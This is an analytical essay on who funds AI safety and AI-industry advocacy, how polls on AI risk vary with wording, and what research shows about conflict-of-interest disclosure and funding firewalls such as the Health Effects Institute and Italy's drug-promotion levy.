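Some of the people attacking AI safety groups also had backers. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argues that industry insiders and political groups were promoting the claim that safety advocates are bought. Tyler Johnston has a stake in the dispute as the founder of the Midas Project, which received one of OpenAI's subpoenas and publishes Model Republic, where the article appeared. Johnston accepts that the safety side has many well-funded groups and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism.

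The most detailed evidence came two months later. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identifies more than 80 influencers on X who were probably paid, over more than a year, to share articles friendly to the AI industry, including attacks on "AI doomers". It traces the campaigns to Urban Legend, a company that hires influencers. One post was labelled as an advertisement and named Build American AI, a group connected to the main donors to Leading the Future. Other campaigns were connected to Innovation Council Action, a group linked to a Trump AI adviser that doesn't have to name its donors.

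The labelled post is good evidence that somebody paid for at least one campaign. For most of the rest, Model Republic infers payment from patterns in what the influencers shared, but people who agree with each other often share the same articles for free. The inference is plausible when dozens of accounts promote the same obscure articles, but it is still an inference, like the claim that a grant explains a think tank's views.

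In an earlier case, in April 2026, someone using the name Michael Chen emailed Encode with loaded questions about an AI bill in Tennessee and offered only a written interview. Chen may not have existed. Model Republic's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* found no trace of a journalist by that name at Chen's supposed employer, a news site whose AI-written articles attacked the AI industry's critics. It also found links between the site and Targeted Victory, a consulting firm that it places at the centre of what it calls OpenAI's political operation. The publicly known donor to that operation was OpenAI's president, not OpenAI itself.

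Both sides were paying people to make their case, which undermines the picture of a grassroots public rising up against paid alarmists. But the critics' funding does not show that safety donors have no influence.

### What voters believe

Poll results on catastrophic risk vary widely with wording. About a quarter of registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026), while almost three-quarters of adults were concerned about human survival (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

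| Date | Poll | What people were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Reuters and Ipsos | Whether AI could threaten civilisation | 61% said it could |
| 29 May–3 June 2026 | The Argument, reported by Jain | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% said it was likely |
| Published 16 September 2026 | Politico, reported by Forlini | How much risk there is that AI will destroy humanity | 63% said at least a moderate risk |
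| Published 30 September 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll | How concerned they are that future AI systems could threaten human survival | 73% were very or somewhat concerned |

The same person could contribute to all of these results, since someone who puts the chance of disaster at 10% might reasonably call it unlikely, call the risk moderate and still be concerned. The jump from 27% to 63% in a few months is therefore weak evidence that anyone changed their mind.

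Wording also affects support for policies. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which 48% of Americans wanted to pause AI development. When Quinnipiac offered four options, only 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and 47% preferred to slow down. Advocates for a pause and advocates for audits could each find a poll that seems to favour them.

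Forlini suggests that fear of AI grew after the administration began its campaign, citing the 63% figure from a Politico poll. But a single poll can't show a trend, and Politico published this one in mid-September, when the attacks were still in their early stages.

Quinnipiac has a better comparison because it asked the same question before and after the attacks. In late September, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. A week later, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly.

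The attacks therefore caused no visible collapse in concern about AI. They might have prevented a rise, since Amodei's essay and the resignation at Anthropic would have increased concern at the same time. Nobody can separate the two effects with national polls taken weeks apart.

The polls also don't show that the attacks backfired. In *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, 52% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI policy. Ortutay and Sanders put disapproval at 67% in October, but 29% of the September sample had answered "not sure", and 73% of those with an opinion already disapproved.

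If the officials persuaded anyone, it was probably Republicans. In the same September poll, Republicans approved of Trump's AI policy by 40% to 18%. Yet when asked "Which do you prioritize most when it comes to AI?", 73% of Republicans chose safety and 18% chose innovation. They could evidently support the president without sharing his officials' priorities. Politico found that 60% of Trump's voters and 70% of Kamala Harris's saw at least a moderate chance of catastrophe. A wider gap in a later poll with the same wording would suggest that the attacks had swayed Trump's voters more than Harris's.

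### Whom voters trust

People can believe a warning without trusting the person who gives it. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 73% were concerned about human survival, so at least 47% must have held both views. Politico found that only 26% considered the industry's warnings a marketing stunt. People may find a warning more believable when it seems to go against the speaker's interests, or they may have become worried without listening to company leaders.

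These results offer little direct evidence about AI safety groups, which most voters have probably never heard of, but they suggest which funding ties would be the most damaging. Calling a group a front for effective altruists means little to somebody who doesn't know the term, but calling it a front for Anthropic connects it to people whom three-quarters of the public distrust. Donations from Anthropic's employees could therefore hurt a group's credibility more than grants from Moskovitz, even if the donations came with fewer conditions.

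Concern about AI also doesn't translate easily into political pressure. In Jain's poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, and the share was only about 7% among voters who thought extinction was likely. A campaign that convinced many more people of the danger might therefore win few extra votes for AI safety laws. The poll came before the warnings and attacks of September, so AI may matter more to voters now.

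### What politicians do with the accusation

Funding ties may matter more in Washington, where officials know the donors' names and decide which groups to meet. A few dozen congressional staff can exclude a think tank from a debate without any change in public opinion. Wilkins (2026) reported in September, in *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified*, that neither party was willing to exploit voters' widespread mistrust of AI companies. Public opinion alone clearly did not move politicians, though Leading the Future's threat to spend heavily against supporters of regulation may have deterred them more than any accusation about donors did.

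Even officials hostile to a movement can adopt one of its ideas. Hashim and Irwin report that in October 2026, a month after Emil Michael called effective altruism dangerous, a new body called the Super Intelligence Force asked him to set up ways to report AI incidents. Coefficient Giving had invited proposals on incident reporting at AI companies. Michael's assignment doesn't show that the funder persuaded anyone, because the break-in by OpenAI's agents that summer gave the government an obvious reason to want such reports.

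### A reason to check, not a refutation

Rejecting a claim because of its source is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy. Ignoring the source is also a mistake, because a report is weaker evidence if its publisher would probably have said the same thing whether or not it was true. In an invented example, a reader gives a claim about AI a 50% chance of being true, then learns that a think tank has endorsed it.

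| Think tank | Would endorse it if true | Would endorse it if false | Chance that it is true, given the endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tie to an interested funder | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Leans towards its funder's view | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Always repeats its funder's view | 100% | 100% | 50% |

At worst, the endorsement provides no evidence and the reader is back at 50%. The funding tie is no reason to think the claim is false. A reader who concluded that AI is safe because donors pay for warnings about it would make a bigger mistake than one who ignored the donors.

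The table also assumes that the reader knows only that the think tank endorsed the claim. If the think tank publishes its data and the reader, or someone the reader trusts, can repeat the calculation, the funder's identity hardly matters for that calculation. The funder may still have influenced which question the think tank asked and which results it left out, so a careful reader would also look for evidence from people with other funders.

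The same standard applies to critics. Paid influencers may be right about chip exports, and Sacks's claim fails because the polling doesn't support it, regardless of his investments. The funder matters most when outsiders can't check the work, as with a forecast of AI's long-term dangers or an evaluation based on a company's confidential data. The public then has to rely mostly on the judgment and independence of the people making the claim, and AI safety advocates often depend on such claims.

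## What disclosure does and where it fails

Disclosure means telling an audience who paid for a piece of work and what ties its author has. It is the cheapest remedy for a conflict of interest, because nobody has to give up any money. Its supporters hope that readers will discount advice from someone with a stake in it, that advisers will avoid ties they would be embarrassed to admit, and that outsiders will use the records to study whether funding and opinions are correlated. Researchers have tested all three hopes and found the least support for the one about readers.

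### The coin jar game

In the best-known test, *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), students guessed the value of jars of coins. Cain's dissertation of the same title, the source of the details here, describes 147 students, some of whom acted as advisers and the rest as estimators. Advisers examined each jar closely and knew it held between $10 and $30. Estimators read an adviser's suggested value and then saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away.

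Estimators earned more for accurate guesses in all three versions of the game. In one version, their advisers also earned more when the estimator guessed accurately. In the other two, advisers earned more if the estimator guessed too high. One of these two versions included a note in large bold type telling the estimator about the adviser's incentive.

| Average | Shared interest | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
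|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's pay per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure raised the advice by $4.00. Estimators became more suspicious and guessed $6.02 below the advice instead of $3.35, but that extra $2.67 didn't offset the extra $4.00 of exaggeration. The increases in the advice and in the estimators' errors are statistically significant, while the changes in pay fall just short of significance.

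Cain and colleagues think advisers felt freer to exaggerate once they had warned the listener, and also exaggerated because they expected the listener to discount their advice. Listeners also find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it. In another experiment in the dissertation, 112 students answered questions such as the size of the US population after seeing a figure 50% too high or too low. Some of them read that the figure came from a person trying to push their answer up or down, but this warning made no measurable difference.

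Cain acknowledges a flaw in the coin game, which is that people tend to underestimate jars of coins, so inflated advice sometimes brought them closer to the truth. The guesses in the last column average almost exactly the jars' true average of $18.16, although they were further off for individual jars. A second study avoided this problem by asking 261 people about the sale prices of four houses, worth about $190,000 on average. Advisers who gained from high guesses suggested about $236,000 when the conflict was hidden and $255,000 when they had to disclose it in handwriting. Estimators discounted the advice significantly this time, but disclosure affected pay much as it had in the coin game.

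Researchers disagree about how far these results apply outside the laboratory, where advisers have reputations to protect. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that the experiments in which disclosure helps usually make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. Those experiments are a poor model of think tanks, whose staff mostly believe what they write. But Cain was defending his own earlier findings, and the coin game probably overstates the danger, because think tanks don't earn more for each dollar of exaggeration.

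### When disclosure helps

In experiments by Sunita Sah of Cornell University, disclosure reduced bias among advisers who thought their profession put clients first and increased it among those who thought self-interest was normal (*Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, 2019). Disclosure apparently reminds people of whichever norm they already hold. Policy research has weaker shared norms than medicine, and an advocate may sincerely see exaggeration in a good cause as part of the job.

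Disclosure can also pressure the listener to follow the advice. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) describes an experiment in which a man offered ferry passengers either $5 or a lottery ticket worth less on average. When he recommended the lottery, 20% took it. When he added that he would get a bonus if they did, 42% took it, even though they trusted him less. They didn't want to cost him his bonus or imply that he was biased. In a similar game with dice, 84% of people followed bad advice when the adviser disclosed the conflict of interest in person, but only 52% did when they learned of it from somebody else.

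A congressional aide who meets a friendly think tank analyst is in a similar position to those passengers. The aide would do better to learn about the analyst's funding beforehand, from a committee clerk or a public database. A person who reads a report alone feels less of this pressure, but could take the funder's name as a sign of quality. Sah found this effect with surgeons who told patients about their own bias towards surgery. In a randomised experiment with about 450 men, 74% of those who heard this disclosure chose surgery, compared with 65% of those who did not. Disclosing Coefficient Giving's funding might likewise impress a reader who respects its judgment, which would increase the funder's influence.

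Disclosure worked best in experiments where advisers could turn the money down. In *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014), advisers helped people guess the number of filled dots in a large grid. When every adviser had a conflict of interest, those who had to disclose it overstated the number by 92 dots on average, and the others by 29. When advisers could choose whether to accept the conflict, 63% accepted it if it would stay secret, but only 33% if they would have to disclose it. With that choice, the average overstatement was 62 dots without disclosure and 8 with it.

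In a third experiment, disclosure was optional, and 23% of advisers accepted the conflict of interest, compared with 39% when they couldn't disclose it. But the researchers told listeners whenever an adviser had chosen not to disclose. Think tanks that publish no donor list seldom face similar exposure, because few readers notice that the list is missing.

Whether disclosure would deter bad ties in AI policy therefore depends on whether groups can realistically refuse the money. A think tank with ten funders can drop one that embarrasses it, but a group that gets most of its budget from Coefficient Giving would have to close if it did the same, so it is closer to the advisers who had no choice. METR refuses money from AI companies and their executives, which shows that groups can avoid some ties, but it had other large donors to turn to.

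### Peer reviewers and patients

Experts might use disclosures better than students guessing at coins. *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) tested this at a medical journal, the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. Over nearly four years, the journal's software sent authors' conflict-of-interest declarations to about half of the reviewers and withheld them from the rest. The trial covered 838 reviewers and 1,480 manuscripts, and each manuscript had reviewers from both groups.

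Reviewers who received the declarations rated manuscripts 2.74 out of 5 on average, and reviewers who didn't rated them 2.70. For manuscripts whose authors had declared a conflict, the averages were 2.96 and 2.85, respectively. If disclosure had any effect, it probably raised scores slightly, and the margin of error rules out a penalty of more than 0.05 points. Yet reviewers told the researchers that conflicts mattered and that they could correct for them. The doctors in Kesselheim's experiment did mark down company-funded trials, but they knew they were taking part in a study of funding.

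Cochrane's comparison of drug trials suggests that ordinary quality checks mostly miss sponsorship bias. This weakens one defence of the reviewers, which is that they had the whole manuscript and could judge the methods directly.

Patients react even less. In a trial of about 1,900 patients, Sah and several colleagues had the Cleveland Clinic send letters before appointments disclosing doctors' industry ties worth $20,000 or more. Many patients took in the information, but the letters changed neither their trust in their doctor nor how often they missed appointments. A sick person can't easily find another doctor without ties, and a legislator with a week to amend an AI bill may have just as little choice of experts.

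### What a compulsory register achieved

The United States has tested disclosure on a large scale since 2014, when the government began publishing payments from drug and device companies to named doctors on a website called Open Payments. Companies have to report even a $15 lunch. According to *Ask a Doctor a Question*, which cites a study in the medical journal *JAMA*, the database shows about $12 billion in payments to more than 800,000 doctors between 2013 and 2022, with a median of $48 per doctor.

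Studies disagree about whether the register deterred payments. *Assessing the impact of the Physician Payments Sunshine Act* (Cheng, Duan and Zhou, 2024) compared four large drug companies' payments from 2012 to 2019 in Massachusetts and Minnesota, which already had disclosure laws, with those in neighbouring states that didn't. In the newly covered states, the companies bought meals for nearly 900 fewer doctors per state each year, but their spending on doctors' travel did not change measurably. *The Effect of Information Disclosure on Industry Payments to Physicians* (Guo, Sriram and Manchanda, 2021) examined $100 million in payments connected with diabetes drugs and found no change on average after the data went online. Payments may have risen for expensive drugs and for doctors who prescribed the most.

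The two findings are compatible. Companies knew disclosure was coming, so before the website opened they may have cut the payments they found hardest to defend. Guo and colleagues would have missed any such cuts because they measured only what happened after publication. Companies may also have given up cheap lunches, which look bad and achieve little, while keeping their most valuable relationships. A funder of AI policy could similarly stop paying for conference dinners and keep making its largest grants.

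After Massachusetts introduced its disclosure law in 2009, prescriptions fell in all three classes of drug examined in *Let the Sunshine In* (Guo, Sriram and Manchanda, 2020), according to Medical Xpress' *The impact of disclosure laws on prescription patterns* (2020). But the state also limited gifts and meals for doctors at about the same time, so disclosure may not explain the whole decline. Another study of Massachusetts found that some doctors didn't respond at all, and UCLA Anderson Review quotes its conclusion that outright bans may be necessary.

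*US Nationwide Disclosure of Industry Payments and Public Trust in Physicians* (Kanter, Carpenter and colleagues, 2019) reports that fewer than 5% of American adults knew about their own doctor's payments or had used Open Payments, the federal register of industry payments to doctors. Yet trust in people's own doctors fell by 0.56 points on a scale from 5 to 25, compared with states that had disclosed earlier, whether or not people knew that their doctor had taken money. The drop is small, and the comparison rests on only 144 people in the earlier states, but it suggests that a register can reduce trust in honest doctors without helping patients identify dishonest ones.

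Open Payments has worked best as a source of data. Researchers can link each doctor's payments to the prescriptions that Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, pays for. *Physician Payments from Industry Are Associated with Greater Medicare Part D Prescribing* gives its main result in the title. The association doesn't prove that the payments caused the prescriptions, since companies have good reason to court doctors who already prescribe a lot. But researchers couldn't have studied the question without the register. Similarly, much of the best evidence on philanthropy, including the match between corporate grants and charities' comments to regulators, exists only because American foundations must publish their grants.

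### Think tanks and their donor lists

No law makes American think tanks name their donors, so outsiders have tried to shame them into it. Transparify rated think tanks around the world from zero to five stars. According to its *What do we rate?*, it gave five stars only to those that named each major funder and stated the amount and purpose of each gift. CMI's *Promoting transparency among nonprofit organizations* reports that Transparify emailed the directors of 169 think tanks months before publishing its first ratings and invited them to put more information online. Like Sah and Loewenstein's advisers, the think tanks could therefore improve before they faced scrutiny, and American think tanks became more open between 2013 and 2016. Transparify last updated its ratings in 2018.

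The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that opposes military intervention abroad, started its own tracker in January 2025. It awards a star each for publishing a donor list, for updating the list every year and for having no anonymous gifts of $10,000 or more. Exact amounts earn two more stars, or a group can earn one by sorting gifts into at least four size ranges. Quincy Institute's *Big Ideas and Big Money* rates 9 of the top 50 American think tanks as fully transparent, 23 as partly transparent and 18 as opaque. (The institute gave itself four stars. Foundations linked to George Soros and Charles Koch helped to start it.)

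Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War* reports that by 2026 the tracker covered 75 foreign policy think tanks, about 40% of which named no donors. The earlier figure was 18 of 50, or 36%, which is a small difference given that the list has grown. On Think Tanks' *Do US think tanks have a financial disclosure problem?* (2025) reports less disclosure in North America, where 35% of the think tanks surveyed disclosed their funders, compared with 67% in Asia. The survey included only think tanks that replied, and probably many smaller ones.

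For AI policy, the tracker's main weakness is that it follows money only from foreign governments, the US government and military contractors. It lists the $1.42 million that the Center for a New American Security received from contractors in 2024, but not what Coefficient Giving paid the centre for its work on AI chips. The Quincy Institute's proposed disclosure law would also omit foundations, though it would cover companies and governments.

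The US House of Representatives' Truth in Testimony rule requires witnesses from outside government to declare federal or foreign government money related to the hearing, and any position they hold in an organisation with an interest in it. They don't have to declare funding from foundations or companies, though some do. A Hudson Institute analyst who testified about military drones named three arms manufacturers that fund the institute. Other witnesses ignore the disclosure form altogether. Between 2021 and 2024, 34% of the think tank witnesses before the House Foreign Affairs Committee came from groups that disclose no donors. A witness on AI licensing could follow the rule without telling the committee that one foundation pays most of the witness's salary.

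The European Union's Transparency Register is stricter about private money. Groups that want to meet senior EU officials generally have to join it, and nonprofits must name any donor who gives more than €10,000 and more than 10% of their budget. A think tank with a budget of €5 million therefore doesn't have to name a donor who gives €450,000. The threshold works well for identifying a dominant funder, which is the main concern in AI safety. But groups report their own figures, and the donor they name may be an intermediary passing on someone else's money.

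### Who names the donors of AI policy groups

The public record on seven groups active in AI policy is uneven. The entries on Redwood Research and SaferAI draw partly on the newsletter *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, which should be read with some caution because it gives $336 million as both Coefficient Giving's total for AI safety and its total for all causes.

| Group | Who names its donors | What remains unclear |
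|---|---|---|
| Center for a New American Security | The group itself, every year | Exact amounts, because it gives ranges |
| Future of Life Institute | The group itself | Little, since one gift pays for almost everything |
| Redwood Research | Its main funder, Coefficient Giving | Who else pays |
| SaferAI | The Survival and Flourishing Fund, for its own grants | How the group handles conflicts, as it publishes no policy |
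| Public First Action | Anthropic, for its two gifts of $20m each | Who gave about $60m of the $80m raised by the end of June 2026, before Anthropic's second gift |
| Leading the Future | Federal election records | Who funds any donor that is itself a nonprofit |
| Innovation Council Action | Nobody has to | Potentially everything |

A group's legal form explains this pattern better than its position on regulation does. A 501(c)(4) can keep its donors private whether it wants more regulation, like Public First Action, or less, like Innovation Council Action.

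Readers might learn little about Redwood's funding from its tax return alone. The group's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, and the return doesn't identify who stopped giving. Coefficient Giving's grants database fills much of the gap, listing about $25 million in grants to Redwood over the years. Disclosure by the funder is better in one respect, because people judge a conflict of interest more freely when someone other than the adviser reveals it. But the public record then depends on which grants Coefficient Giving chooses to publish.

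A donor list on a website also does little to inform someone who has just read a report or heard a witness. The paid social media post that named Build American AI disclosed a sponsor when it was published, but readers learned only an unfamiliar name and not who was behind it.

Even a clear label such as "supported by Good Ventures" doesn't show readers which way to adjust. In the coin game, people still corrected too little when the note stated exactly what the adviser wanted. If a policy report stated that the funder supplies 60% of the group's budget, paid for this particular study and saw a draft, readers could tell a general grant from something closer to a commission.

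### How money loses its donor's name

A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity such as Fidelity Charitable. The donor takes a tax deduction when paying into the account and later recommends which groups should receive the money. The charity legally owns the money, so its tax return lists the grants as its own, and the public can't see which account each one came from. Suppose an AI company's founder recommends a $3 million grant from such an account to a think tank. If the think tank lists "Fidelity Charitable, $3,000,000" in its yearly disclosures, it could earn all five of the Quincy Institute's stars without revealing the founder.

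A private foundation can also fund a think tank through a sponsoring charity. The foundation's tax return lists its grant to the charity and the charity's return lists its grant to the think tank, but no public record connects the two.

Other intermediaries make funding harder to trace without trying to hide anything. METR's $17 million came through the Audacious Project, which combines many donors' gifts. A grantee may list Coefficient Giving as its funder while the grant appears on Good Ventures' tax return, so someone searching by name could count one source as two. If the unnamed nonprofit that holds Moskovitz and Tuna's Anthropic shares makes grants, a recipient could disclose the nonprofit's name and most readers still wouldn't recognise the connection to Anthropic.

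Rules requiring groups to name the original source of a grant would help, but they would be hard to apply. A think tank often doesn't know whose account a grant came from, and a donor who wants to stay hidden can add another intermediary. It would be simpler for groups to report what share of their income came from sources they couldn't identify.

### The case for donor privacy

The strongest legal argument for donor privacy comes from the civil rights movement. In 1958 the US Supreme Court ruled that the NAACP could refuse Alabama's demand for its membership lists, because members whose names had become public had lost their jobs and faced threats of violence. In 2021 the court also struck down a California rule that made charities report their major donors to the state in confidence. The state had accidentally put many of those names online. One of the charities that sued was part of Charles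 Koch's political network, so the protection covers billionaires as well as people with good reason to fear exposure.

Some donors in AI policy also have good reason to stay anonymous. An OpenAI engineer who gives $5,000 to a group that criticises OpenAI might worry about losing a promotion, and a Republican who supports AI regulation might not want to be linked to a movement that the administration has attacked. OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics showed that a company may want to know who funds them. If small donors stay away for these reasons, advocacy groups will depend even more on a few billionaires who can withstand the publicity.

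Disclosure can also discredit good advice. In *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice*, Sah and Feiler (2020) ran six experiments on advisers who gave sound advice but had to disclose a conflict, and Sah warns that listeners may then reject advice they should have taken. The most open groups suffer most from this. Critics can map AI safety money in detail largely because its main funders publish so many of their grants, while much of the industry's 501(c)(4) money goes undisclosed.

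These arguments are much stronger for the engineer than for Good Ventures or Anthropic, which can defend themselves and are large enough to change what a group says. A group could separate the two cases fairly well by naming everyone who supplies more than 5% of its budget and leaving the rest anonymous. It could also report the share of its income that came from employees of AI companies, say 12%, to disclose the tie without naming the employees.

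## Rules that separate funders from the work they fund

A firewall is a rule or structure that limits a funder's freedom to steer a study, whereas disclosure only tells readers who paid for it. Funders can steer research at five points, and a firewall that doesn't cover all of them may achieve little.

- Topic: a funder that chooses the question can get accurate research that still misleads, as food companies did by paying for studies of exercise. Somebody else has to write the questions, even if the funder suggests the general subject.
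- Researcher: a funder can pick a scientist whose views it already knows. This is much harder in an open competition judged by people the funder didn't appoint.
- Drafts: a funder that reads a draft can ask for softer wording. E&E News' *Science adviser allowed oil group to edit research* reports that Tony Cox, a statistician who oversaw a scientific review of US limits on soot, let the American Petroleum Institute, an oil lobby group, edit his research. Cox denied that the group had offered meaningful edits.
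- Publication: a researcher in San Francisco found that a generic thyroid drug was equivalent to the branded version, but had to withdraw the paper at the last minute because the contract gave the sponsor final approval. The paper did eventually appear. The University of California has banned such contracts, according to the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023), the record of a workshop.
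- Renewal: a funder that obeys every other rule can still stop paying.

### How the Health Effects Institute works

In 1977 the United States began requiring carmakers to test the health effects of their exhaust. The companies and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) distrusted each other, and each used science mainly to defend its position. In 1980 they set up the Health Effects Institute (HEI), a Boston nonprofit that both would fund. *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence* (Greenbaum, 2022), a talk by HEI's then president, describes its rules, and the EPA's latest grant record, reproduced by HigherGov, adds some of the steps.

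1. The EPA, the carmakers and others tell HEI what they want to know, and HEI writes a research plan for the next five years.
2. About once a year, HEI's Research Committee invites proposals. Outside scientists review them, the committee picks four to eight, and the board checks the process before approving the money.
3. The researchers must report every analysis they performed, including those that found nothing. They may also publish in journals.
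4. A separate Review Committee, which had no part in choosing the study, writes a critique. HEI publishes it together with the report.

Sponsors of the Health Effects Institute (HEI) influence the general subject of its research, but they have no say in choosing, overseeing or reviewing the studies. They regain some power every five years, when they decide whether to keep funding HEI. The institute needs separate committees to choose and review studies because people who chose a study have a reason to want it to succeed.

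The EPA's head and the main industry sponsors must both approve the board members of the Health Effects Institute (HEI), so neither side can fill the board with allies. The board then appoints the committees without asking the sponsors. HEI also takes no policy positions, because its directors worry that people would read later findings as a defence of its earlier recommendations.

### The Six Cities reanalysis

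The hardest test of these rules involved research done by others. In 1993 a Harvard team published a study that had followed 8,111 adults in six American cities for 14 to 16 years. Death rates were 26% higher in the city with the most fine soot than in the city with the least. A larger study of 552,138 people, using American Cancer Society data, found that death rates were 17% higher in the most polluted of 50 cities than in the least polluted. In 1997 the EPA used both studies to justify new limits on soot. Some critics demanded the raw data, but the researchers had promised participants confidentiality.

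Harvard and the American Cancer Society asked HEI to organise a reanalysis and agreed to open their data to whichever team it chose. HEI's board appointed an expert panel, which held a competition and picked a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. Interested parties could suggest questions early on through an advisory board. Other scientists then reviewed the results, and the original authors' comments appeared in the same volume.

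Krewski, Burnett and colleagues, in *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000), found a few coding errors that did not materially change the results. They put the excess in death rates at 28% for the six cities and 18% for the larger study, almost the same as the original figures. The link between soot and deaths remained when they tried many other statistical models, but it was weaker when they included sulphur dioxide, another pollutant, or allowed for similarities between neighbouring cities. The Health Effects Institute's reviewers added that no single study could prove that soot was the cause.

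The EPA, the industry and Congress had all supported having a reanalysis, but not everyone accepted its result. Fox News' commentary *The EPA's Secret Science* dismissed the findings because volunteers had collected the cancer society's data from friends and neighbours. Harvard Magazine's *Air quality's critical impact on U.S. mortality rates* reports that critics in Congress and at the EPA itself attacked the Six Cities study as "secret science". The firewall did narrow the argument, because after 2000 critics could still question the data or the causal claim but could no longer plausibly say that the Harvard team had miscalculated.

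### What HEI costs and who pays now

The Health Effects Institute (HEI) spent $15.7 million and took in $13.3 million in the year to June 2025, according to its *HEI Annual Report 2025* (2025). The table shows where the income came from.

| Source | Year to June 2024 | Year to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| EPA, for air pollution research | $4.3m | $2.2m |
| EPA, for research on energy production | $2.4m | $5.1m |
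| Industry | $5.3m | $5.3m |
| Other | $1.0m | $0.6m |

The EPA still supplied more than half of the total, but the balance has shifted in the original programme on air pollution. If all the industry money went to that programme, the EPA's share of the two sponsors' contributions fell from 45% to 30% in a year. A gap between grants may explain part of the fall, because a new grant began in September 2025. However, the new grant is worth $15 million over five years. The previous decade's was worth $25 million, according to the EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019). At $3 million a year, the EPA would supply about 36% of the two sponsors' contributions.

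This matters because HEI's independence rests partly on having two sponsors with opposing interests. Carmakers still can't choose a study or edit a report, but if they threatened to leave at the next renewal, the threat would now be more serious.

The rules also cost money. The Health Effects Institute (HEI) spent $816,000 on planning and choosing studies and $403,000 on reviewing them, or about 25 cents for each dollar of the $4.8 million it spent on research. Its *HEI Sponsors* page lists several other backers, including ExxonMobil, Open Philanthropy and the American Petroleum Institute, the group that Cox allowed to edit his work. At HEI, the petroleum institute can pay for research without seeing a draft it could change.

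### Italy's levy on drug promotion

Italian law requires drug companies to fund independent research. Each company owes the Italian Medicines Agency (AIFA) a percentage of what it spent on promotion the year before, excluding staff costs. The rate was 5% when the research programme began in 2005 and is now 7%, according to AIFA's *Self-certification and 7% contribution* (2025). A company that spends €100 million on promotion owes €7 million whatever the studies find, and can reduce that amount only by spending less on promotion.

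Researchers compete for part of this money through the research programme. *Rare disease clinical trials in Italy (2022–May 2026)*, by De Paola, Galliccia and colleagues (2026), who work at AIFA, counts 282 studies from nine rounds between 2005 and 2018. A round in 2025 offered €17.8 million.

AIFA's *Independent clinical research* lists comparisons between medicines, which companies often avoid, as one of the programme's aims. *Italian program for independent research on drugs* (Traversa, Masiero and colleagues, 2016) followed 62 of the early studies, all on rare diseases. Of the 39 that were randomised trials, 22 compared one active treatment with another.

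One of those trials studied severe haemophilia A, in which people lack a clotting protein. It compared the protein taken from donated plasma with a newer, genetically engineered version in 251 previously untreated patients. Those who got the newer version developed antibodies against it at 1.87 times the rate of those who got the plasma version, which is also far cheaper. A company that sold the newer version would have had little reason to pay for this trial.

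The programme was slow, though. By late 2015, 23 of the 62 studies had published nothing, and the rest had taken a median of just over six years to publish after signing the contract. The publication rate of 63% was similar to that of other medical research. In a survey that Traversa and colleagues cite, 59% of trials approved by ethics committees in three countries reached full publication.

A levy also leaves the government in charge. The programme was on hold in early 2016, partly because of what Traversa and colleagues call "some skepticism about the role and the quality of independent research". It has since resumed, but De Paola and colleagues find that noncommercial trials are a small and shrinking share of Italian rare-disease research. The levy has protected the studies it paid for but has not made the rest of the field much less dependent on companies.

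### The alcohol trial and the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World

The NIH, the US medical research agency, planned a $100 million trial of whether one alcoholic drink a day protects against heart disease and some other conditions. Drinks companies pledged most of the money. They paid it through the Foundation for the NIH, a charity that was supposed to keep donors away from the scientists. NIH rules also barred staff from soliciting gifts.

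In June 2018 an NIH working group reported that staff had courted alcohol companies since 2013, hidden this from colleagues, and favoured one researcher before the competition for the grant opened. The trial was too small and too short to detect a rise in cancer, so it could have shown the benefits of drinking while missing a major harm. The NIH's director, Francis Collins, ended the trial.

The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World began in 2017, when the tobacco company Philip Morris International pledged about $80 million a year for twelve years. The foundation promised that the company would not influence its research. But the foundation's mission included moving smokers to less harmful products, and Philip Morris was already selling a device that heats tobacco instead of burning it. The World Health Organization urged governments not to work with the foundation, and the deans of 17 North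 American schools of public health said they would refuse its money. Philip Morris ended the arrangement early, in 2023.

| | Health Effects Institute | NIH alcohol trial | Foundation for a Smoke-Free World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | A regulator and the industry it regulates | Several companies that wanted the same answer, plus the NIH | One company |
| Topic | Sponsors comment on a five-year plan | Staff pitched the trial to the companies | Set by a mission that suited the company |
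| Researcher | Open competition | One favoured before the competition | Chosen by the foundation |
| Renewal | Both sides, every five years | The companies' pledges covered most of the cost | The company alone |

Both failures happened despite formal firewalls. The NIH's firewall separated the companies from the trial once it was under way, but the important conversations took place earlier, while staff were deciding what to study and who should do it. The tobacco foundation's promise covered how it spent its money, but the founding gift had already settled the foundation's purpose.

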